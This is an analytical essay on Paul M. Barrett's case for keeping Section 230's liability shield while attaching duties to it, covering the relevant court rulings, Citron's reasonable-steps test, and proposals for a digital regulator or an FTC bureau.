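# Paul M. Barrett on Section 230 and Liability for Platforms and Generative AI

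## The liability shield and Barrett's case for keeping it

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a United States federal law enacted in 1996, protects websites and online platforms from most lawsuits over material that other people post on them. Someone defamed by a Facebook user, for example, can sue the user but generally cannot sue Facebook. The same applies to Yelp reviews and readers' comments under news stories. By 2020, both major presidential candidates wanted to abolish this liability shield. In *Regulating Social Media*, Paul M. Barrett (2020) argued that Congress should keep it but require platforms to do something in return.

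Barrett was then deputy director of the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, a research center at New York University's business school. He had joined NYU full-time in 2017 after more than 30 years as a journalist. Poynter's *Paul Barrett* page lists The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg Businessweek among his employers. In 2023 he was still deputy director and was also senior research scholar. According to RFK Human Rights' *Paul Barrett* page, he has written more than a dozen white papers and many opinion articles on the risks of social media and generative AI. He has since left the Center. Tech Policy Press' *Paul M. Barrett* page describes him as the Center's former deputy director and an adjunct professor at the NYU School of Law. In July 2026 the Center gave his old post to Ralph Bunche.

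### What the statute provides

Section 230's official heading in the U.S. Code, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, suggests what worried Congress at the time. Most of the litigation, though, concerns subsection (c)(1), which does not mention blocking. It bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." Publishers are legally liable for what they print. A service that does not count as the publisher of a user's post is therefore not liable for it, and the injured person has to pursue whoever wrote it.

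Subsection (c)(2) covers the opposite complaint, that a service removed a user's post. It rules out liability for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access to" material that the service considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable," even if the material is constitutionally protected. Together the two clauses let a company moderate as much or as little as it likes, because it does not become liable for what it leaves up and has a defense for what it takes down.

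Section 230 shields a company only from liability for information supplied by another "information content provider," defined as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content. A company that writes its own defamatory article is therefore as exposed to liability as any newspaper. The words "in part" make this limit harder to apply, because a company can contribute to content that a user started.

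Section 230 also does not limit the enforcement of federal criminal law. It does not affect intellectual property law either, so a film studio can still sue a video site over pirated films. It does override state law that conflicts with it. In April 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking. Victims can now bring certain federal civil claims against a service, and state prosecutors can bring charges where the conduct would also violate the federal trafficking or prostitution statutes. The good-faith moderation clause still applies to those civil claims.

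### The problem it solved

Two New York cases explain why the law is written this way. In 1991 a federal trial judge held that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for allegedly defamatory content on one of its discussion forums. As Barrett recounts it, the judge reasoned that CompuServe had carried the material passively and knew nothing about it, much like a bookstore with a libelous book on its shelves. Four years later a New York state court held Prodigy, a rival service that screened its bulletin boards, liable for a defamatory post that got through. The court reasoned that Prodigy had acted like a book publisher by deciding what could appear on its boards.

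After the two rulings, an internet company in 1995 had reason to think it was safe if it never looked at its forums, but liable for everything it missed if it tried to remove pornography or abuse. Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden drafted Section 230 largely to undo the Prodigy ruling. Senator James Exon had a rival plan to impose civil and criminal penalties on people who transmitted offensive material online. Congress passed both. The Supreme Court soon struck down the main parts of Exon's plan under the First Amendment, leaving little besides Section 230 in force.

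### How far the courts took it

Judges read the new law broadly from the start. In 1997 a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that the word "publisher" also covers distributors. The CompuServe ruling had rested partly on the company's ignorance of the post, which suggests that a distributor who did know might be liable. After *Zeran*, knowledge made little difference. Barrett cites a 2019 case in which a man's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating site Grindr and sent more than 1,000 men to his home and workplace looking for sex. Grindr ignored the man's many complaints, and Section 230 still defeated his claim that the company had designed the site negligently.

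Judges argued most fully about the law's reach in the Second Circuit's *Force v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019). American victims of Hamas attacks in Israel between 2014 and 2016, or their families, sued Facebook under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which allows civil claims against those who give terrorists material support. They alleged that Facebook had failed to take down Hamas pages. They also made a newer claim, that its algorithms had put Hamas content into the attackers' newsfeeds and suggested like-minded users to one another as friends.

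Two of the three judges held that Section 230 barred all the federal claims. Judge Christopher Droney wrote for them that arranging other people's material so that it reaches interested readers is what publishers do, and that an editor who puts a story on a homepage is also recommending it. Even if Facebook did this far better than its predecessors, Droney saw no sign that Congress meant to take the shield away from companies that become "especially adept at performing the functions of publishers."

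The plaintiffs' remaining argument was that Facebook had itself helped to develop the content. The court applied the material contribution test, under which a service becomes a developer only if it contributes directly and materially to what makes the content unlawful. In earlier cases, courts had treated two companies as developers: a marketing company that told its partners how to edit fake news stories advertising weight-loss products, and a roommate-matching site that made users pick from ready-made answers to discriminatory questions. Facebook had not edited the content, and its algorithms matched content to readers by the same factors "whether it concerns soccer, Picasso, or plumbers."

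Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part, arguing that Facebook's suggestions are its own messages. Through them, Facebook tells a particular user that he will like a particular person or group, and it builds real networks of people. Katzmann compared this to an acquaintance who studies everything you have written, then phones to recommend another author and passes on her photo, contact details and links to her work. Nobody, he argued, would call that caller the publisher of the other author's books. He accepted that the law's text was broad, writing that Congress had "grabbed a bazooka to swat the *Stratton-Oakmont* fly", a reference to the Prodigy case. But he saw "mission creep" in stretching a law about shielding children from obscenity to cover introducing terrorists to one another.

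Katzmann's dissent is narrower than its rhetoric suggests. He agreed that Facebook was immune for failing to remove Hamas accounts. In a footnote, he also left the newsfeed and advertising algorithms immune, along with the video recommendation algorithms on the limited facts pleaded. His reason is not obvious, since a post at the top of a newsfeed also carries the message "you will like this." He must therefore have been relying mostly on his second point, about building networks. He also conceded that these plaintiffs might never have been able to tie the algorithms to the attacks. Above all, he wanted Congress to revisit the statute.

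Eric Goldman, who blogs about internet law, took the opposite view of the result in *Second Circuit Issues Powerful Section 230 Win to Facebook*, writing that the ruling should end any remaining hope for suits of this kind. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on May 18, 2020, according to SCOTUSblog's *Force v. Facebook Inc* page. That left the matter with Congress, but the president stepped in ten days later.

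### Two calls for repeal

On May 28, 2020, shortly after Twitter put warning labels on his tweets about voting by mail, Donald Trump signed an executive order against what he called online censorship. In the order, he directed the Commerce Department to ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to interpret Section 230 more narrowly, and the Federal Trade Commission to look into unfair practices by the platforms. He then tweeted "REVOKE 230!"

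Barrett thought the order should have no formal effect, because the two commissions are independent and do not ordinarily take instructions from the White House, and only Congress can rewrite a statute. He also thought Trump had misread the Constitution, since the First Amendment protects Twitter's right to comment on a president's tweets and does not protect the president from Twitter. He found "scant evidence" for Trump's underlying complaint that platforms suppress conservatives, citing two analyses by The Economist and one by a researcher at the American Enterprise Institute. This is weaker support than it sounds, because both Economist analyses concern how Google handles news, and Trump's quarrel was with Twitter. President Joe Biden revoked the order in May 2021.

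Biden told the New York Times editorial board that Section 230 "should be revoked, immediately," complaining that Facebook would not fact-check false Trump ads about him. Barrett argued that revoking the law would not achieve what Biden appeared to want, which was fact-checking of political ads, because it would not require anyone to check anything. At most, it would have let Biden sue. Barrett agreed that the worry behind the demand was sound, citing an Anti-Defamation League survey in which 28 percent of Americans reported severe online hate or harassment that year.

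One candidate wanted platforms to remove less and the other wanted them to remove more, yet both proposed repeal, and they could not both have been right about its effect. Francis, a staff member at the *Minnesota Law Review*, warned that repeal could backfire on either camp. Critics of censorship might see more posts removed, and critics of misinformation might get less moderation.

### The argument against repeal

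Barrett's own case starts with the cost of going to court. Facebook, with annual revenue of $71 billion, could afford to defend the lawsuits that would follow repeal, but a start-up, a small forum or a news site with a comments section could not. Barrett quotes Mike Masnick, the editor of the blog Techdirt, who wrote that Facebook doesn't need Section 230 and "The rest of us do." Masnick owns a small site with comments, which gives him an interest in the matter but also makes him a fair example of the people Barrett has in mind.

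Without the shield, a company's safest course would be to delete whatever anyone complains about, because hosting any one post earns it almost nothing, while a lawsuit over that post could ruin it. The judges in *Zeran* likewise feared that services facing liability for every message "might choose to severely restrict the number and type of messages posted." Barrett admits that some people would complain with good reason, because a post had bullied or defamed them. But the targets of the next #MeToo campaign and companies trying to silence whistleblowers would also demand removals, and they would succeed more often than they do now. He borrows the New Yorker writer Anna Wiener's description of an internet "less like an electronic frontier than a well-patrolled office park."

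The largest companies, the ones both candidates were angry at, have "armies of defense lawyers" and may no longer need the shield to survive. Repeal would therefore do the most harm to services that had done nothing to provoke it, and might well leave Facebook with fewer competitors.

This is a forecast, and Barrett supports it with informed opinion rather than figures on what such lawsuits cost or how many sites they would close. If Congress repealed the law and the courts went back to the 1990s rules, some services would follow CompuServe's example and stop reviewing what users post. Barrett describes that incentive in his history of the law, but his predictions about repeal are nearly all about excessive deletion. A mixture seems likelier, with cautious sites deleting too much and others giving up moderation altogether. That outcome would be no better, and it arguably strengthens his conclusion.

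Some witnesses before Congress have disagreed with Barrett outright. Stanger (2024), a political scientist at Middlebury College, told a House committee that the law had damaged democracy and mental health and that repeal had "potential for positive gains with a multiplier effect." The Knight First Amendment Institute's *To Repeal or Not to Repeal Is Not the Question* is closer to Barrett's view. It argues that repeal would do little about the problems lawmakers want to solve and would make some worse.

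The point about small sites also depends on how quickly the shield ends a case. In August 2026 Masnick reported, in Techdirt's *section 230* archive, a Ninth Circuit ruling that Section 230 is only a defense against liability, not an immunity from suit. He considers early dismissal the whole value of the law, and if small sites lose early dismissal, the shield protects them much less than Barrett assumed in 2020. However, courts may still dismiss cases early even if they treat Section 230 as a defense. The Second Circuit also called it an affirmative defense in *Force* and still upheld the dismissal of the case before any discovery.

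### Why he would not leave it alone

Although Barrett thinks repeal would do great harm, he also rejects leaving the law unchanged, mainly because its beneficiaries have changed. Congress wrote it for small and vulnerable companies, but by 2020 a few very large ones dominated the internet and received the same deference. He cites a University of Chicago report that called the exemption from liability a "hidden subsidy worth billions of dollars." Broadcasters receive something comparable in their spectrum licenses, but the FCC supervises them, while the platforms supervised themselves.

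Most Americans did not trust technology companies to make the right decisions about what appears on their sites. In a Knight Foundation/Gallup poll from June 2020, 44 percent of respondents said they trusted the companies "not much," and another 40 percent said "not at all." The poll shows that self-regulation had lost public confidence, but it is much less useful for deciding what should replace it, since someone who thinks Twitter deletes too much and someone who thinks Facebook deletes too little would both have answered "not at all."

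Barrett would keep the shield but attach duties to it, with a new federal agency to enforce them. A company that refused the duties would lose the protection. Joshua Benton responded within days in Nieman Lab's *Should the government use Section 230 to force the tech giants* (2020). He accepted Barrett's picture of the internet after repeal but used it against the rest of the plan. Congress could pass any of the proposed duties as ordinary laws, he argued, and punish violations with fines. Tying them to Section 230 would expose a niche forum that cannot meet them to the same lawsuits Barrett wants to protect it from.

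## The conditions Barrett would attach to the shield

Barrett would put two conditions on the liability shield, both borrowed from law professors. Under the quid pro quo condition, a platform keeps the shield only if it accepts a list of duties. Under the reasonable-steps test, a platform that is sued can use the shield only if it shows the court that it takes reasonable care against illegal uses of its service.

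### Where the conditions come from

Ellen Goodman of Rutgers University argues that Section 230 benefits platforms without requiring anything in return. In a 2019 report for the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, she and her co-authors called the shield a hidden subsidy and proposed giving platforms a choice between taking on extra duties and losing some or all of the protection. Barrett describes this as regulation that is, in a sense, optional, because a company may refuse the duties.

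Barrett expects few companies to refuse the conditions. Small companies could not afford the lawsuits, and large ones would fear losing users and advertisers. More than 1,000 advertisers had joined the #StopHateForProfit campaign against Facebook and other platforms in 2020. His argument about large companies is shaky, because he also says that the largest may no longer need the shield to survive. The threat of losing it therefore matters least to the companies he most wants to change. Pressure on them would have to come from advertisers, and he concedes that it "remains to be seen" whether their boycott would have a lasting effect.

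Danielle Citron, then at Boston University, devised the reasonable-steps test. She and the journalist Benjamin Wittes first drafted statutory language for it in *The Internet Will Not Break* (Citron and Wittes, 2017). In the version Barrett adopts, the shield covers only a service that "takes reasonable steps to address unlawful uses of its service" where those uses "clearly create serious harm to others." As Barrett explains it, a judge would decide whether a company meets the test when the company asks the court to dismiss the case before trial. The judge would look at the company's policies and practices as a whole, so a generally careful company would keep the shield even if it had failed this particular plaintiff. Judges would work out what "reasonable" means case by case, as they already do in negligence law.

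### The duties

Barrett leaves the choice of duties to Congress but offers a sample, which he does not mean to be complete:

- Recommendation algorithms must not favor extreme and unreliable material in order to keep users engaged.
- Platforms must explain how they moderate and publish detailed figures on what they remove, down-rank or demonetize. They should also disclose what they promote, to whom, and how their advertising works.
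- Platforms must remove content that their own fact-checkers find demonstrably false, where today they might only label it or rank it lower. They may keep a copy in a closed archive for researchers.
- Platforms must have an effective procedure for answering users who report harmful content. Barrett counts this as one of the "reasonable steps."

The rule on algorithms comes from the Stigler report. Barrett leaves out the report's proposal that platforms pay a small share of their revenue into a fund for accountability journalism. The report offered its examples as duties for larger platforms, but Barrett's list has no size threshold, although small sites are his main reason for keeping the shield.

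The disclosure duties build on the PACT Act, a bill that Senators John Thune and Brian Schatz introduced in June 2020. It would have required platforms to explain their moderation policies, publish quarterly figures, notify users of removals within 14 days, and let them appeal. Larger platforms would have had 24 hours to take down anything a court had found unlawful. Barrett endorses the bill's general aim of transparency and wants to go further, mainly on promotion and advertising.

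He thinks less of the EARN IT Act, from Senators Lindsey Graham and Richard Blumenthal, which would have removed the shield from claims and prosecutions over child sexual exploitation, including those under state law. He cites civil libertarians who warned that platforms fearing liability would also delete lawful material, such as safety information for teenagers and posts by LGBTQ people. He adds that the bill would not address anything else Section 230 covers. The worry about over-deletion also applies to his own plan, but less strongly, because a company that took reasonable steps would keep its protection, whereas EARN IT would have removed it however careful the company was. Neither bill passed in that Congress.

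### *Herrick v. Grindr* under both rules

The 2019 case of Matthew Herrick, whose former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr, is a good one to try the test on. By Citron's account, Grindr received more than 100 emails about the impersonation and still did not block the internet addresses involved.

Under current law, such a case ends quickly. Herrick's former boyfriend wrote the fake profiles, which makes them third-party content. Herrick argued that the app was negligently designed, but the judges concluded that he was trying to hold Grindr responsible for the profiles. They dismissed his complaint, so Grindr never had to explain what it had done with his messages.

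Under the reasonable-steps test, Grindr would have had to defend its practices. Herrick's allegations look bad for Grindr, but the test concerns a company's general practices, and Herrick could hardly know how Grindr treated everyone else's complaints. To find out, a judge would need Grindr's records and probably testimony from its staff.

If Grindr had failed the test, Herrick would still have had to prove that it owed him a duty of care, broke it and so caused his injuries, and Grindr could have answered that the former boyfriend caused them. Plaintiffs do lose at this stage. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), relatives of a terrorism victim sued over YouTube's recommendations, and the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether Section 230 covered those recommendations. Inside Class Actions' *The U.S. Supreme Court Punts on Section 230 in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) explains that the Court then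 avoided the question because most of the complaint failed under the anti-terrorism statute itself.

The test may also change less than it seems to in a negligence case like Herrick's. A company that took reasonable steps was probably not negligent, so the court would be deciding nearly the same question twice. The test would matter more in a defamation case, where a site's good general practices are not normally a defense.

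### Early dismissal

Whether a judge could apply the reasonable-steps test at the start of a case matters a great deal for the small sites Barrett wants to protect. Citron (2023) has since said, in *How to Fix Section 230*, that the version she wrote with Wittes "would preclude early dismissals." A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss has to accept the plaintiff's account of the facts, and any plaintiff would dispute that the company had been careful. The two sides would then have to exchange evidence, and a jury would decide both what the company did and whether it was enough.

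Barrett's plan has a serious problem. A hobby forum with an excellent record would keep its shield, but only after paying for much of the lawsuit that the shield is meant to prevent.

Citron has since narrowed the test. It would now apply only to claims about intimate privacy violations (such as nude images shared without consent), cyber stalking and cyber harassment. In every other kind of case, companies could seek early dismissal as they do now. Sites that deliberately solicit or keep up such abuse would lose the shield outright. Congress would also spell out the reasonable steps, so that companies would not have to guess what a jury might want. Platforms would have to:

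- give people a way to report abuse;
- have a process for dealing with the reports;
- try to stop the abuse from recurring;
- keep logs that help victims identify their abusers;
- take down intimate images, real or fake, that someone posted without the subject's consent;
- remove content that a court has ruled unlawful.

If Herrick's allegations are true, Grindr would have trouble with the second and third of these. The case would still need evidence and a jury. Citron suggests in a footnote that Congress might let a judge settle the matter after limited fact-finding, as judges do when a defendant says the court has no jurisdiction over it. She is not sure that the constitutional right to a jury trial would allow this.

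She admits that some companies would settle weak claims to save money, and that some would delete lawful posts because somebody complained. She calls it "a fair point" that start-ups would struggle with the cost, but answers that small sites can do enormous damage. She cites Anon-IB, a site for non-consensual intimate images that probably has few employees and has tormented thousands of women and girls. This is a good answer for sites like Anon-IB but a weaker one for the hobby forum, which would be better off relying on the narrower scope of the new test.

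The law review that published Citron's article invited a reply from Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a history of Section 230. In *What Was the Purpose of Section 230?*, Kosseff (2023) called the revised plan the most nuanced of the available proposals but still had some of his concerns about side effects. The International Center for Law & Economics also supports a reasonable-steps condition in *A Path Forward for Section 230 Reform*, but only with changes to civil procedure and a safe harbor that would limit the cost of litigation.

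A post on Techdirt, Masnick's blog, republished by Above the Law, called the idea that websites have no incentive to behave without a legal threat "a completely false narrative." Citron in effect answers this by pointing to the thousands of sites that earn advertising fees from intimate images they have solicited. Both may be right about different companies, since Facebook can lose advertisers who are disgusted by its content and a revenge-porn site presumably can't. That is a reason to prefer Citron's narrower test to a general one.

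In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech to…*, Cope (2026) reported for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that *California v. Meta*, the ruling Masnick criticized, also stops a company from appealing immediately when a trial judge denies it Section 230 protection. If a judge wrongly ruled against a forum on reasonable steps, the forum might then have to go through the entire case before a higher court could correct the mistake.

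### Falsehoods and the First Amendment

Barrett says the quid pro quo condition avoids First Amendment objections because the government would demand only transparency and accountability and, apart from enforcing criminal law, would not dictate what may appear online. The disclosure duties fit that promise fairly well, but the duty to remove falsehoods does not, since much false speech is lawful.

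Barrett could reply that the platform's own fact-checkers would decide what is false, and that no official would review a post. He could add that a platform may always decline the bargain. But Congress would still decide what happens to lawful speech once a fact-checker has rejected it. Courts are also wary of letting the government attach conditions to a benefit to get something it could not order directly.

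The duty also has a practical flaw. It covers only what a platform's fact-checkers have found to be false, so a platform that employs no fact-checkers doesn't have to remove anything. This comes close to what the Cato Institute calls the "moderator's dilemma," the incentive not to review content that Section 230 was written to end. Congress could fix this flaw by requiring platforms to check facts, but that would make the constitutional problem worse.

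The rule on algorithms is harder to judge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a feed that a platform compiles under its own content standards as the platform's expression. It left open the status of algorithms that respond only to what users do. Barrett's rule targets algorithms that optimize for engagement, so it may be less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. But someone would still have to decide which material is "extreme and unreliable," and it is difficult to see how they could do so without judging content.

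The reasonable-steps test is easier to defend. Tech Policy Press' *Section 230 Reform Naysayers Ignore Clear Problems Online and the Clear Solutions* answers the First Amendment objection by pointing out that the test concerns unlawful conduct and doesn't require platforms to act against speech that is merely awful. Barrett blurs this distinction a little when he asks for a procedure to handle reports of "harmful" content, a much wider category than unlawful conduct.

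### Passing one condition and failing the other

Barrett does not say how the two conditions fit together, but he writes that legislators "also" should adopt Citron's language, which suggests that a platform would need to satisfy both. If so, a forum that deals promptly with every report of harassment but publishes no statistics could lose its protection in a defamation suit unrelated to statistics. This is a concrete example of Benton's objection from 2020.

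If either condition were enough, a large company could publish its figures, adjust its algorithms and ignore people like Herrick. Barrett seems to want neither result. A workable law might punish breaches of the disclosure duties with fines and make the shield depend only on reasonable steps. The Stigler report's phrase "some or all" leaves room for something like this, since it allows a partial loss of protection. But duties enforced by fines are ordinary regulation, which removes much of the bargain in which companies accept duties in return for the shield.

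### Recommendation algorithms in court

While Congress debated conditions, plaintiffs asked the courts to narrow the shield directly. Barrett's Center, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, opposed this in a brief filed in *Gonzalez* in January 2023. Its *Gonzalez v. Google Amicus Brief* (2023) argues that an exception for recommendations would in effect undermine all of Section 230. The brief states the position of the Center, where Barrett was then deputy director, and is not his personal statement. It is compatible with his 2020 report, in which he wanted Congress to set terms for recommendation algorithms and did not propose that judges remove them from the shield.

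The federal government told the Supreme Court that Section 230 covers hosting content but not the design of targeted recommendations. Several justices could not see where to draw that line. Justice Elena Kagan said that "you can't present this content without making choices." Gorman (2026), in *Amicus Curiae Brief of TechFreedom in Support of Defendants-Respondents and Affirmance*, written for a think tank that defends Section 230, infers that the Court avoided the issue partly because no sound line exists. That may be so, but in its three-page opinion the Court gave only the weakness of the plaintiffs' claims as its reason.

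The Third Circuit did limit Section 230's protection for curated feeds in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died attempting a dangerous "challenge" that TikTok had shown her on its For You Page. The Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak* recounts that a trial judge dismissed her mother's suit in 2022, treating algorithms as publishers' tools. After *Moody*, the appeals court reasoned that if a curated feed is the platform's own expression, it is not information provided by somebody else, and Section 230 does not cover it. Rasin (2024) summarizes the court as holding that the algorithm was too creative to qualify for protection.

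This goes well beyond Katzmann's dissent in *Force*, which left Facebook's newsfeed protected. Nearly every site selects or ranks what it shows, so it is unclear what the shield would still cover if other courts agreed. Huddleston (2026) warns that the litigation costs could be significant, particularly for smaller platforms. Barrett makes the same argument against repeal.

Most appeals courts have not agreed, so for now the protection a recommendation algorithm gets depends on where the plaintiff sues. Gorman cites rulings for the platforms from the Second, Fourth, Ninth and D.C. Circuits, and in October 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review the Fourth Circuit's ruling. New York's appellate courts have also sided with the platforms, in a case about the May 2022 mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. Survivors and relatives of the victims claimed that social media had radicalized the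 gunman by recommending racist and violent content to him, according to the Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). A trial judge let the suit proceed, but the Appellate Division, Fourth Department's *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) reversed that decision. Goldman (2026) reported on November 28, in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, that the state's highest court had ruled for the companies too.

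Other plaintiffs avoid the subject of content as far as they can and sue over product design features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications. Gorman objects that these features are useless without something to watch, and that nobody would get addicted to videos of paint drying. This shows that the harm requires content, but not that content caused it, because the same videos might be much easier to stop watching without autoplay. The argument is now before a court in Los Angeles, where a young woman won a verdict against Meta and Google for harm to her mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms.

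Rulings like *Anderson* remove the shield from a whole activity, no matter how careful the company has been. Under Barrett's plan, a careful company could keep the shield, so platforms that opposed conditions in 2020 might prefer them now.

### Bills to repeal or amend the law

Congress has not adopted either of Barrett's conditions. The closest it has come is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent. Reagle, in *Moderation and §230*, counts it as the first exception to the shield since the sex-trafficking law of 2018. The duty resembles one on Citron's revised list, but Congress imposed it directly, much as Benton had recommended, rather than making the shield depend on it.

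Lawmakers have also continued to propose repeal, now with a delay. In 2024 Representatives Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone circulated a one-sentence draft to end Section 230 after December 31, 2025. Brown (2024), in *The Worst Section 230 Bill Yet*, attacked the draft for its lack of nuance. The law remained in force after that date. A Senate bill from December 2025, the Sunset Section 230 Act, would repeal it in two years unless Congress enacts a replacement. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

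## The regulator that would enforce the conditions

Judges would apply the reasonable-steps test, but only when somebody sues. Barrett's other duties, such as publishing moderation figures and keeping algorithms from favoring extreme material, need someone to check on the platforms all the time. Barrett asked Congress to create a federal Digital Regulatory Agency to do this.

### How the agency would work

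The agency would be independent and led by a bipartisan group of political appointees confirmed by the Senate. Barrett wanted to pay its professional staff well enough to attract top people, including some from the industry. He pointed out that broadcasting, drugs and Wall Street each had an expert regulator and the internet had none. He admitted that the idea conflicted with the spirit of Section 230, since Chris Cox had told the House in 1995 that he did not want "a Federal Computer Commission with an army of bureaucrats."

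The agency would regulate disclosure and procedure, not individual posts. Barrett discusses at length a model with a similar division, from the Transatlantic Working Group, a research project at the University of Pennsylvania. Under that model, platforms must publish their rules, explain how they enforce them, tell users why a post was removed and let them contest the decision. The regulator could also inspect the algorithms that rank and recommend content. Barrett expected companies to fight these inspections hardest, because they regard the algorithms as their most valuable trade secrets. He thought disclosure would improve moderation indirectly, by causing public outcry or prompting journalists and regulators to investigate.

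The duty on algorithms does not fit this division well. Barrett leaves it to the agency's staff to work out how to enforce it, so they would have to judge which material is extreme. He does not say whether the agency could fine a company that broke its duties or would have to declare that the company had lost its liability shield, a much heavier penalty.

Barrett mentioned that Congress could give the job to the FCC or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but he preferred a new body because of an argument from Philip Verveer, a Washington lawyer who had worked at the FCC. Verveer called the older agencies "encrusted" with bureaucratic custom and with long-standing readings of their statutes that industry had heavily influenced. Verveer had just co-authored a Harvard study proposing a Digital Platform Agency, so he was not neutral. That agency would have dealt with competition and consumer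 protection, and the study did not directly address harmful content.

### Prevalence

Facebook made the most concrete proposal for what a regulator might measure. In March 2019, Mark Zuckerberg called for outside bodies to set standards on harmful content. In February 2020, Monika Bickert, the company's vice president for content policy, proposed basing the standards on prevalence, meaning how often users view harmful material after moderators have tried to remove it. The government would set a limit for comparable platforms. A company that exceeded it might face closer oversight or have to follow an improvement plan, and could be fined for repeated, systematic failures.

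Facebook estimates prevalence by sampling what people see. In August 2020 it put violent and graphic content at no more than 8 views in every 10,000. Adult nudity and sexual activity came to 6, and child nudity and sexual exploitation to 5. At Facebook's upper figure for violent content, someone who looks at 200 items a day would see a violent one about every six days, and a billion views would include 800,000 views of violent content.

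Suppose the agency set the limit at 10 views per 10,000. Facebook would pass, and a rival at 15 would have to improve or eventually pay. But a company at 12 could get down to 9 by reclassifying a quarter of its violent videos as news, without changing what anyone sees. Barrett recognized this risk and the simpler one that a company might deliberately undercount. A company could also lower its figure by counting more total views, such as by including every item that a user scrolls past.

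Barrett's answer was to let regulators watch employees do the calculations. He added, correctly, that the agency would need some statistical sophistication. If the true rate is 8 violent items per 10,000 views, a random sample of 10,000 views could easily contain 5 or 11. The agency would need a much larger sample before it could fairly fine a company whose rate is near the limit.

Defining the harmful categories is a harder problem. Barrett says a properly structured system would avoid censoring particular posts, because companies would be reducing categories they themselves consider harmful. But a common limit means very little if each company writes its own definitions. If the government writes them, it decides which lawful images count as harmful and then fines companies for showing too many. An average can also hide severe harm to one person. The fake profiles of Matthew Herrick on Grindr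 sent men to his door, but they would barely have changed the company's prevalence figure.

Prevalence is still more informative than some of the figures that Facebook has advertised. *Enhancing the FTC's Consumer Protection Authority to Regulate Social Media Companies* (Barrett and Warnke, 2022) discusses the company's claim that software catches more than 95 percent of the hateful content it removes before any person notices it. According to an estimate in a leaked internal document, Facebook might act on as little as 3 to 5 percent of the hate on its site. If it removed 40 out of 1,000 hateful posts and software found 38 of those first, Facebook could report a 95 percent success rate while 960 posts stayed up.

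Barrett suspected that Facebook liked the prevalence idea partly because it expected to score better than its competitors. He called it "a promising regulatory idea that deserves consideration" but left it out of his formal recommendations. The 2022 white paper also omits the idea and calls for disclosure without numerical limits.

### Brill's objection

Julie Brill, a former FTC commissioner who was then a senior lawyer at Microsoft, told Barrett that partisanship would ruin the new agency. She expected it to end up like the Federal Election Commission, subject to political thinking that would "go back and forth." Barrett took her to mean paralysis. The election commission does often deadlock, because neither party may hold more than three of its six seats and most important decisions take four votes. But her words could at least as easily mean that the agency would reverse itself whenever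 power changed hands.

Splitting the regulator's seats evenly between the parties prevents sudden reversals but risks deadlock. An odd number of seats avoids ties, though it usually gives the president's party control. Barrett asked for a bipartisan group but didn't say how many members it should have or how they should vote.

Barrett agreed that the concern was serious. The agency would need unusual cooperation in Congress and a president more interested in governing than in stoking division, and even then it might run into the trouble Brill predicted. But he replied that "the possibility of failure shouldn't preclude constructive experimentation," because the existing system was not working. That is a reason to try something, but not necessarily a new agency. Barrett's own example also supports Brill's concern. He cited the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which opened in 2011 after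 the financial crash, as proof that a crisis can produce a good regulator, but then said that the Trump administration had done its best to disempower it.

### From a new agency to the FTC

In the February 2022 white paper, written with Lily Warnke, a former fellow at the Center, Barrett proposed giving the job to the FTC. Barrett and Warnke do not mention the complaint that the older agencies were "encrusted." They call the FTC's existing consumer protection powers "the most promising strategy" and note that it had already fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy. They would still add a new digital bureau inside the FTC, and they suggest increasing the commission's budget by roughly $500 million a year.

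The bureau would enforce "procedurally adequate" content moderation, which means clear rules, clear enforcement practices and a way for users to appeal. Federal law already forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and Congress would declare that operating a large platform without such a system is one. The FTC could then bring its own proceedings or ask a court for an injunction and penalties. Congress would forbid the FTC from telling platforms what their rules should be or what to do about any post.

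Barrett and Warnke's model is the FTC's case against the Wyndham hotel chain. The agency alleged that Wyndham had promised customers data security and then neglected it, which let thieves run up millions of dollars in fraudulent card charges. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the case proceed, and Wyndham settled. In their view, a platform cheats its users in the same way if it advertises rules against hate speech but does not maintain a system capable of enforcing them.

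The comparison works well for deception, because the FTC only has to check a company's conduct against its promises. It works less well for unfairness, which requires a "substantial injury" that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. Barrett and Warnke define that injury as unwelcome exposure to harmful content, including content that casts doubt on elections. To prove it, the FTC would have to argue that particular kinds of speech caused harm, which is close to the judgment Barrett and Warnke want to keep it from making.

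Under the 2022 plan, a platform that promised little moderation would have few obligations. Barrett and Warnke accepted that Gab and Parler, which advertised their light moderation, would not necessarily have to change their policies. They thought mainstream companies were "extremely unlikely" to cut back moderation significantly, because users and advertisers would leave. That forecast has not held up well. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The plan would not have let the FTC object to the new rules, only to a failure to enforce them.

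The white paper fixes two weaknesses in the 2020 plan. It applies only to large platforms, which Congress would define by users, revenue and workforce, so hobby forums would be exempt. It also imposes the duties directly, much as Joshua Benton had recommended, instead of making Section 230's protection depend on them. Changes to Section 230 are now a secondary part of the plan. Barrett and Warnke ask Congress to say that the law is no defense against the FTC, and to lift its protection for specified harms, such as terrorism or stalking, where an automated system has amplified the content.

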